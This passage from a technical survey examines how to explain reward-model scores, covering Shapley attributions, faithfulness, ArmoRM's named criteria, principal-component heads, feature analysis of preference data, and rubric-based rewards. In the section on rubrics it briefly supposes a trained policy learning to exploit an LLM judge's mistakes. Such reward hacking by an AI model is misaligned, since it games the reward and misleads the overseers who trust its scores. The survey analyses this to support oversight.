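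To choose between the two splits in the table, we need to know what moves h along each axis. Suppose researchers make a response more accurate and change nothing else. If h moves from (3, 1) to (4, 1), only the first original coordinate changes, and "accuracy" is a reasonable label for it. If h moves from (3, 1) to (4, 2), both original coordinates change but only the first rotated coordinate does, so the label fits that rotated coordinate better. The researchers would have to repeat this on many responses and check that changing other qualities doesn't affect the labeled coordinate.

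The test has to change something in the response or in the layers that produce h. Changing h itself along an axis would not help, because the score is linear in h and would change by exactly the amount the arithmetic predicts, whichever axes we use. Measuring the size of a term cannot replace the test, as Nadaf's comparison of exact terms with activation swaps showed.

### When qualities interact

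Adding up the effects of individual qualities may be the wrong way to explain a score. Suppose a reward model gives a response 1 if it is both correct and safe, and 0 otherwise. For a response with both qualities, removing either one lowers the score by 1. These two effects sum to 2, twice the original score.

The Shapley value, a 1953 rule for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game, makes the credits add up. Start with none of the qualities and add them one at a time in random order. Each quality gets credit for the change in score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. In the example, whichever quality arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5. For a set N of n qualities, the credit for quality i is

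φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all the sets of qualities in N that leave out i, |S| is the number of qualities in S, and v(S) is the score of a response that has only those qualities.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The credits must sum to the score minus the score with no qualities present. Interchangeable qualities must get equal credit, and a quality that never affects the score must get none. If the score is the sum of two scores, each quality's credit must be the sum of its credits for the two. The equal split in the example comes from the equal-credit condition. Nothing in the reward model corresponds to half a point for correctness, since a correct but unsafe response scores 0. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four conditions are often too restrictive for explaining models, and drops the equal-credit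 condition so that known causes can get credit before their effects.

Very different reward models can have the same Shapley values:

| The model gives | Both qualities | Only one | Neither | Cost of removing one from both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 if either is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

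From the Shapley values alone, we couldn't tell whether making the response unsafe would cost it the whole score, half of it or nothing.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, users of certain attribution methods can't in general do better than random guessing about what happens to the output when a feature changes. The result covers methods whose credits always sum to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which treat each feature on its own when a model just adds up separate effects. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, is one of these.

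For example, suppose the score depends only on length, rising from 0 for an empty response to 3 at 300 words, then falling to 2 at 400 and 1 at 500. Compared with an empty response, a 400-word response is credited +2 for its length, yet making it longer would lower its score. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may be a good guide to a particular model, but one can't tell from the attributions alone. Linear models are an exception. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model many times on changed inputs.

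Shapley values also depend on what it means for a quality to be absent. Sarpong and Commey use a product of two features, which behaves like our first model. For an input that has both features, the correct attribution depends on the input it is compared with. If that input has neither feature, each feature gets 0.5. If it already has the first feature, the second gets all the credit.

Correlations in the data can also lead an explanation to credit a feature that has no effect on the score. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hiring model whose output depends only on whether an applicant is male, in a population where all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in an applicant's missing features from other applicants who match on the known ones. For a man who lifts well, it gives equal credit to being male and to lifting. Versions that fill in the missing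 features independently of the known ones give lifting no credit. A similar calculation on a reward model could credit length for a score that depends only on accuracy, if accurate responses in the data tended to be long.

Another practical problem with text is producing a version of a response that lacks some qualities but keeps the rest. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of qualities, and 20 qualities have over a million combinations.

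### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. People's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise the faithful one would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

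An explanation can help people do their jobs and still be unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it. If a reward model favours long answers, explanations that attribute its scores to accuracy would reassure overseers and make the bias harder to find.

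A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Suppose people care about accuracy but not length, and a reward model estimates accuracy from the number of citations. Longer answers contain more citations whether or not they are accurate, so the model learns to subtract something for length. A faithful attribution would show this penalty, and readers who take the attribution as a list of what people like would wrongly conclude that people dislike long answers. Statisticians call a variable like length here a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values and many other popular methods give weight to suppressors.

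Building a reward model from named criteria does not guarantee faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing claims that a model is interpretable by design, using the same tests as for any other explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines verbal descriptions of models' internals, argues that the test must be able to refute the explanation. We could derive predictions from the explanation, intervene on the model and check whether the predictions hold. Some explanation methods fail a much cruder check, because their output stays the same after researchers replace the model's weights with random ones.

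No explanation is likely to pass every test. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and ask whether that is enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### One score or a general tendency

A local explanation describes why one response got its score, and a global explanation describes what a reward model tends to reward. One can be a poor guide to the other. In the length example, adding words to a 400-word response would lower its score, but if most responses have between 100 and 300 words, the model still tends to favour longer ones.

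Many methods explain a single output of a complex model by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simpler models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. They argue that such approximations are useful to people who know where they fail but can mislead everyone else.

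Overseers can use local explanations to investigate a suspicious score, and global explanations to predict the scores of responses the policy has not yet written. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two for game-playing agents by decomposing the reward behind single decisions and summarising the agent's overall behaviour.

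Forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a 2017 proposal, is one test of whether people can predict a model's behaviour. People see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to work out the output. This would be too easy with an additive decomposition, since they could add up the parts. A better test would be to show people explanations of some scores and ask them to predict others.

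### Why this response rather than that one

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so "Why did this response score 4?" has no definite answer without a comparison. With a preference pair, we can ask why one response scored higher than the other.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Explanations that answer this are called contrastive. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Pointing to the beak and feathers is a poor answer to "Why a crow and not a magpie?", because magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

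Miller separates questions about an imagined alternative from questions about two actual events. "Why did this response score 4 and not 6?" is about an imagined alternative, whereas a preference pair consists of two real, scored responses. To explain the gap between the scores, we need something that contributed to one and has no counterpart in the other. If both responses are equally polite and the score is a plain sum, politeness explains none of the gap, however much it adds to each score.

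When qualities interact, a quality that both responses share can still be necessary for the gap between their scores. If the reward model requires both correctness and safety, and only one of two safe responses is correct, correctness explains the gap of 1. But there would be no gap if both responses were unsafe. Miller discusses a similar case, in which a dropped cigarette explains why a barn burned down. The fire also needed oxygen, but people don't mention it because a fire in any other barn would need it too.

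The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that "Why P rather than Q?" takes less to answer than "Why P and not Q?", which requires a full explanation of P and another of why Q did not happen. He was replying to an objection, reported by Miller, that the two questions mean the same thing, so a contrastive question is just an ordinary question about a more complicated fact. For a reward model, answering "Why P and not Q?" would mean explaining both scores completely when we only want to know about the difference.

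The explanation of a score depends heavily on what the input is compared with. Merrick and Taly explained why a lending model had rejected an applicant with a high income. When they compared the applicant with all applications, the explanation attributed almost none of the result to the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio. When they used only accepted applications, it attributed some of the result to each of the three. Averaging over many comparisons can also hide an important factor. In their model of bicycle rentals, the time of day was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons for one prediction, but its average effect was tiny because its positive and negative effects cancelled out.

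Whoever chooses the comparison therefore has some control over the explanation, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that people could use that control to discourage others from challenging a decision. A preference pair may be a poor comparison, for instance if the preferred response is both more accurate and longer.

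## Separate scores for separate criteria

Developers can build a reward model that scores a response on each of several named criteria and then combines the scores into one reward. They can choose the criteria before training or look for them afterwards in preference data. Either way, the result resembles the decomposed game rewards in the last section, except that nobody defined the reward for a written response as a sum.

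### Ratings for several qualities at once

To train a model to score each quality separately, developers need separate ratings, which preference pairs don't contain. In multi-attribute datasets, raters score each response on several qualities. For HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, a larger dataset, GPT-4 rated instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and added an overall score.

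Many developers convert these ratings into preference pairs and train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object that this wastes information, since a response rated 5 against one rated 1 produces the same label as a 3 against a 2. The label also no longer shows which quality made the difference. They instead trained a reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), directly on the ratings.

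They wanted a reward model that overseers could inspect and correct. If 40% of a score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, people would see the bias and could remove the length part. Few developers have followed them. Of the reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested, only ArmoRM splits its score into named parts.

### How ArmoRM computes a score

Wang and colleagues started with a finished Bradley-Terry reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They froze its body, so that its activations h no longer changed, and replaced the final layer with one that has 19 outputs. Each output is a sub-score for one criterion,

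r_i = w_i · h

and linear regression finds the weights w_i that minimise the average squared error

Σ_i (w_i · h − rating_i)²

The ratings came from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Rated examples | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
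| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety (yes or no) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one general score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a language model's verdict |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The regression skips missing ratings, such as code style for a response from HelpSteer. They kept similar criteria apart, for example HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had rated them under different instructions. This stage takes little compute because the body is frozen. They saved the activations once and fitted the new layer on an ordinary processor.

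Most of the sub-scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity sub-score from each of the others:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i to make the rank correlation between r_i′ and verbosity zero across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.35, while a shorter one that scores 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.5 and now ranks higher.

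The last component, a gating network, sets the weights. It reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 weights g_i(x) that are never negative and sum to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) · r_i′(x, y)

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. In an example with only two criteria, a response has adjusted sub-scores of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the gating network assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the response scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it scores 0.32.

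No dataset records the right weights for a prompt, so the gating network has to learn them from preference pairs. Wang and colleagues used ten preference datasets and the loss

−log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a learned scale β. The scale is necessary because the ratings lie between 0 and 1, and without it the score gaps would be too small to express a confident prediction. Only β and the gating network change at this stage.

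Two responses to the same prompt get the same weights, so the gap between their scores can be divided exactly among the criteria. Suppose a rival response has 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, the original response wins by 0.11, gaining 0.18 on helpfulness and losing 0.07 on safety. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it loses by 0.52, gaining 0.04 on helpfulness and losing 0.56 on safety. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide this kind of contrastive explanation, which shows why one response scored higher than the other.

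### Accuracy in 2024 and since

ArmoRM topped the RewardBench leaderboard in 2024 with a score of 89.0. The Bradley-Terry model whose backbone it reused scored 83.6. The gains came mainly from reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4) and difficult chat questions (76.8 versus 65.1), while ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat.

It is hard to say how much of this came from having named criteria, because ArmoRM also had extra training on ratings and preference pairs. The comparison doesn't include a single-output model with the same extra training, or a model with 19 outputs and fixed weights.

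Plain scalar models have since overtaken ArmoRM. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2, while one of their own models with the same number of parameters scores 84.1. Their models output one number and use only the Bradley-Terry loss, but they were trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for ArmoRM. They also found that no variant with an altered loss beat the original on average in a family of 27-billion-parameter reward models. Developers who want accuracy therefore have little reason to adopt named criteria, and the case for these criteria depends on whether they explain anything.

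### Do the names describe the sub-scores?

Benchmark accuracy can't show whether each score measures the criterion it is named after. Swapping the labels "honesty" and "code style" would change no scores or rankings, so the RewardBench result would still be 89.0.

The regression gives better evidence, because it fits each sub-score to ratings of the quality that the sub-score is named after. A blog post by Wang, Xiong and colleagues gives an example from HelpSteer's validation data, a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The dataset rated it 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

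But a sub-score can predict ratings of a quality without measuring that quality. If accurate responses in the dataset are usually long, a "correctness" sub-score can predict the ratings by tracking length, and the high correlations with verbosity suggest that something like this happened. Subtracting verbosity removes the correlation on UltraFeedback as a whole, but the correlation may persist on other prompts. The subtraction can also penalize necessary length, since a thorough answer to a difficult question has to be long.

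The frozen body limits what the sub-scores can measure. A linear layer can only use information that is already in h, and the body's original training aimed at predicting preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests how accurately one can predict six named qualities from a model's internal representations. It includes both ArmoRM's body and the language model on which developers built that body:

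| Quality | Language model | ArmoRM's body |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 72.2% | 81.4% |
| Helpfulness | 62.4% | 67.7% |
| Correctness | 42.4% | 44.9% |
| Coherence | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| Complexity | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Verbosity | 54.2% | 62.9% |

Preference training made verbosity much easier to predict and correctness only slightly easier. ArmoRM's correctness sub-score therefore had little to work with.

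A sub-score is also just as hard to interpret as the single score it replaces. If a response gets 0.8 for helpfulness, an overseer still doesn't know what about the response earned that score, because ArmoRM computes it as another weighted sum of activations. GPT-4 rated some of the criteria, including truthfulness, so the "truthfulness" sub-score predicts GPT-4's rating, including any mistakes GPT-4 tends to make.

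### Do the weights give the reasons?

For the synonym question, the largest coefficient was 0.199 for code complexity, even though the question has nothing to do with code. The next largest in magnitude were −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The negative coefficient makes sense, because every other sub-score has some verbosity subtracted from it.

This is likely because the code complexity ratings all came from programming tasks. The regression didn't constrain the sub-score on other responses, such as a list of synonyms, and the gating network could give it weight on any prompt where it helped predict preferences. The label describes what the ratings measured on code and may be wrong elsewhere. Even with a large coefficient, a sub-score that is nearly equal for two responses contributes almost nothing to the gap between their overall scores.

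When two sub-scores always rise and fall together, preference data can't determine their separate weights, as with accuracy and length in the earlier example. If correctness and truthfulness moved together this way, a larger weight on correctness would be an accident of training, and an overseer could misread it as a sign that the prompt calls for correctness more than truthfulness. This could easily happen with ArmoRM's 19 criteria, which include two kinds of helpfulness, two kinds of instruction following and several overall ratings.

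Overseers can see the weights for any prompt, but not why the gating network produced them. Someone would have to interpret the network itself to find out, and it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about six million parameters. Its only input is the prompt, so the weights don't depend on the response. If a harmless question gets a dangerous answer, the weight on safety may be too small for the low safety sub-score to matter.

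### Criteria that nobody listed

ArmoRM's 19 criteria are fixed before training, so it can attribute a score only to those. None of them covers flattery, so if the preference data favored flattering responses, the effect would have to appear under another criterion, perhaps helpfulness, or as a shift in the weights. An overseer would see a plausible breakdown with no sign that flattery had affected the score.

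Adding a criterion requires a new set of ratings. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that detailed human ratings are expensive and that ratings from GPT models can introduce biases. Ordinary preference pairs are much easier to collect, so this team and others have tried to find the criteria in them.

### Directions along which responses differ

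Luo and colleagues take an existing reward model or language model and compute, for each preference pair, the difference between the two activations:

z = h_chosen − h_rejected

They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. With activations of 2,048 numbers, this produces 2,048 directions. Each can serve as the weights of a final layer, which makes it a small reward model that they call a head. Since the directions span the whole space, any final layer w is a weighted sum of them, w = Σ k_i w_i, and its score is the same weighted sum of the heads' scores.

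People's choices have almost no effect on these directions. The analysis uses the average of zzᵀ, a matrix that records how the entries of z vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z but doesn't change zzᵀ. The directions therefore describe how responses differ, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. Labelled examples are needed to establish which directions matter to people and which end of each they prefer.

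Luo and colleagues do offer an argument that preference training picks out the same directions. Writing Σ for the matrix and λ for a positive penalty on large weights, they derive

Σw = (2λ/c) · w

which is the equation that principal components satisfy. The constant c comes from approximating 1 − σ(t) near zero as ½ + ct. But that makes c equal to −¼, and a matrix of this kind can't turn a vector into a negative multiple of itself, so the only solution is w = 0. The case for the method has to rest on its results.

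Luo and colleagues ran the method on 550,000 preference pairs and tested the first 100 heads on categories of response such as humour and scientific rigour. With a reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one head chose the preferred response in 96.4% of the humour comparisons, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single output trained on the same data. They picked the best head using the test results, which inflates its score, but not by enough to explain the 96.4%. Each category had a little over 80 examples, so the best of 100 heads guessing at random would get about 64%.

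But the heads don't correspond neatly to qualities. The best head for humour was also among the best for user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the heads to work out what each one measures. As with the rotated axes in the last section, directions chosen by a mathematical rule may not match any concept people have a word for.

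A further experiment combined the 100 heads, using five labelled examples from each category to set the weights:

| Accuracy over five categories | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained output, no adjustment | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (uniform), weighted | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads (Gaussian), weighted | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, weighted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

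Principal components did best in both cases, but on the Gemma-based model, one set of random directions gave almost three quarters of the improvement. Random directions aren't chosen to represent human values, so much of the gain must have come from having many heads and a few examples to weight them with. Using more than 100 heads helped little.

### Features of the data, with names

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) names the differences between responses and then checks whether the names fit. It separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if both responses in every pair take a secular view, the dataset can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional answers.

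Their method has three steps, which they repeat for each dataset.

1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, processes both responses in a pair. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, another model reads up to 300 new pairs and says which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these verdicts correlate significantly with its activity.
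3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ)

Here z_j is the activity of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it accompanies longer responses.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. To measure how much the features explain, they used all of them to predict people's choices and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. A handful of named features therefore recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

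Some of the features should worry anyone who trains on these datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, often when the other response was toxic. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets are training on contradictory standards. They can locate the contradiction using the feature list, but could not do so using the wide score ranges of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

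Movva and colleagues also had written explanations from some annotators, which their method had never used. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features and rated all of them as interpretable and 41 as helpful. These ratings measure plausibility, while the match with annotators' explanations is some evidence of faithfulness to the annotators, if people can report why they chose as they did.

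An accurate description of a preference can still suggest the wrong reason for it. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so people were probably rejecting off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

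Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, has a similar aim but prompts a language model to describe the data. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the dislike of refusals on LMArena, which the prompting method missed.

### Dimensions that people can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues reverse the order of these two methods by naming the dimensions before finding the directions. They show a language model pairs of options and ask for reasons to choose each one, then have it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. The language model then compares options on each dimension separately. A Bradley-Terry model turns those comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in an embedding model's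 output that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

A preference model can then learn from the named dimensions alone. If u holds the differences between two options on each dimension, and y is 1 when a person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, the method finds the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log σ((2y − 1) · u·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, which comes directly from the person. After each choice, the person sees a few sentences about what the model would infer from it, such as that they love emotionally deep films, and can correct these sentences.

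Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with hypotheses that they registered in advance. In one, 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose between films. Everyone made 20 choices. A third of the participants in each experiment saw no inferences, a third could keep or remove each one, and a third could adjust it on a five-level scale. The table gives the change in accuracy when predicting choices held out from training, in percentage points:

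| Change to the preference model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people adjust inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these gains are statistically significant, and the one decrease is not. Named dimensions did at least as well as the same number of principal components, even though principal components capture more of the variation between options. Restricting a model to concepts that people use did not make its predictions worse, and when the model had only 20 choices to learn from, its predictions were considerably better than with random directions.

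Despite the decrease for films, people who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to the uncorrected model's. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, although the corrections had not improved accuracy. Asking people whether an explanation of their preferences seems right is evidently a poor substitute for testing it on new choices.

Neither experiment involved responses from language models, where the method looks weaker. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how well the dimensions cover four kinds of option:

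| | Dimensions | Variance captured | Share of the best possible | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

The "best possible" is the share of variance that the same number of principal components would capture. For language-model responses, that is about 43%, so 15 directions could describe much of the variation, but the 15 named dimensions, such as "conciseness" and "clarity", miss most of it. An independence of 0.54 means that, on average, the other dimensions predict 46% of the variation in each one, so the labels overlap, much as ArmoRM's do.

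The 6% may make the dimensions look worse than they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed it from responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so the two responses usually answered different prompts. A recipe and a legal summary differ mainly in subject, which has no bearing on which of two recipes is better. The dimensions might account for more of the difference between two answers to the same prompt. A small share of the variance might also include most of what people care about, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

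### From the data to the reward model

Researchers with a complete and correct list of the preferences in a dataset still wouldn't know what a reward model trained on that dataset had learned. The features found by Movva and colleagues and the dimensions of Wojtowicz and colleagues come from embedding models rather than from a reward model. Luo and colleagues often use a reward model's activations, but they fit new heads to those activations and don't explain the model's original output.

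Experiments by Malik and colleagues show how far two reward models can diverge when the data are the same. They trained many reward models on an identical mixture of preference pairs and reported the best one for each base model. These are the RewardBench 2 scores for two base models of similar size:

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
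| Mathematics | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| Staying on topic | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| Equally good answers | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The two models have nearly equal average scores, but the Llama-based model scores about ten points higher on safety and the Qwen-based model about ten points higher on mathematics. Both were trained on the same data, so a description of that data would not distinguish them.

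Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models do. This held when they compared only models with the same source of training data. A list of what annotators preferred would not reveal this tendency. Similarly, ArmoRM's labels would not reveal values that came with its body. Christian and colleagues compared words for achievement with words for relationships in a set of models that included ArmoRM, and none of ArmoRM's 19 criteria would have led an overseer to make that comparison.

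Training can also exaggerate a preference that is in the data, as it did with the slight preference for longer answers in WebGPT. The regression by Movva and colleagues would have correctly estimated the strength of the annotators' preference, but that estimate would have been badly misleading about the strength of the reward model's.

Researchers can test whether a feature of the data matters to a reward model by changing the data and retraining. Movva and colleagues did this for the dislike of refusals on LMArena. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was most active, a new reward model scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark. This is strong evidence that the original labels on those pairs had led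 the model to prefer unsafe answers. However, repeating the test for every feature takes a lot of compute, and it measures the effect of the selected pairs, which may have more in common than the described feature.

An easier option would be to keep the named features but fit the regression to the reward model's score gaps instead of people's choices. The coefficients would then describe the model that developers intend to use. But they would still be correlations, and a feature that merely accompanies whatever the model responds to could get the credit, as sustainability did.

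## Written checklists combined into one reward

Developers can also write the criteria themselves and have an LLM judge check each response against them. The judge needs no preference pairs, and anyone can read the criteria before training starts.

### From safety rules to a checklist for every prompt

OpenAI's rule-based rewards were a forerunner. When annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to state the desired behaviour directly instead of collecting new labels each time something like this went wrong. They wrote yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user, and had a language model estimate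 the probability that each was true. The reward was

R_total = R_rm + Σ_i w_i φ_i

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the φ_i are the estimated probabilities and some combinations of them. The weights w_i came from synthetic responses whose correct order followed from the rules.

The quality of the grader mattered a lot. On 518 responses the researchers labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. The policy trained with the checklist reward scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels. However, a policy trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8.

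These rules covered a few types of request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each open-ended question in medicine and science its own rubric. A language model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote 7 to 20 items that a judge should be able to check without outside knowledge. It also labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

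One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The table paraphrases the rubric and adds the weights that they gave each category in training:

| Item | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total bicarbonate needed | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
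| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, which gives 780 mEq in total | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Warns about the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

### Two ways to reach one number

In explicit aggregation, the judge checks every item separately and the reward is a normalised weighted sum:

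r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets item j and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. An overseer who has the verdicts can recompute the reward exactly.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the rating is still partly opaque, like other scalar rewards. Overseers know which items the judge read, but not which ones it considered met or how it weighed them against each other.

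Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

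They also compared sources of rubrics on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training:

| What the judge had when rating responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

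Much of the benefit over plain ratings therefore seems to come from expert knowledge, which a reference answer can also supply. The importance labels contributed little. In a separate test, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall items made no difference.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the trained policies on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored higher there too. The multiple-choice scores are less exposed to this problem, and they rose much less.

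### Minor items can outweigh the one that matters

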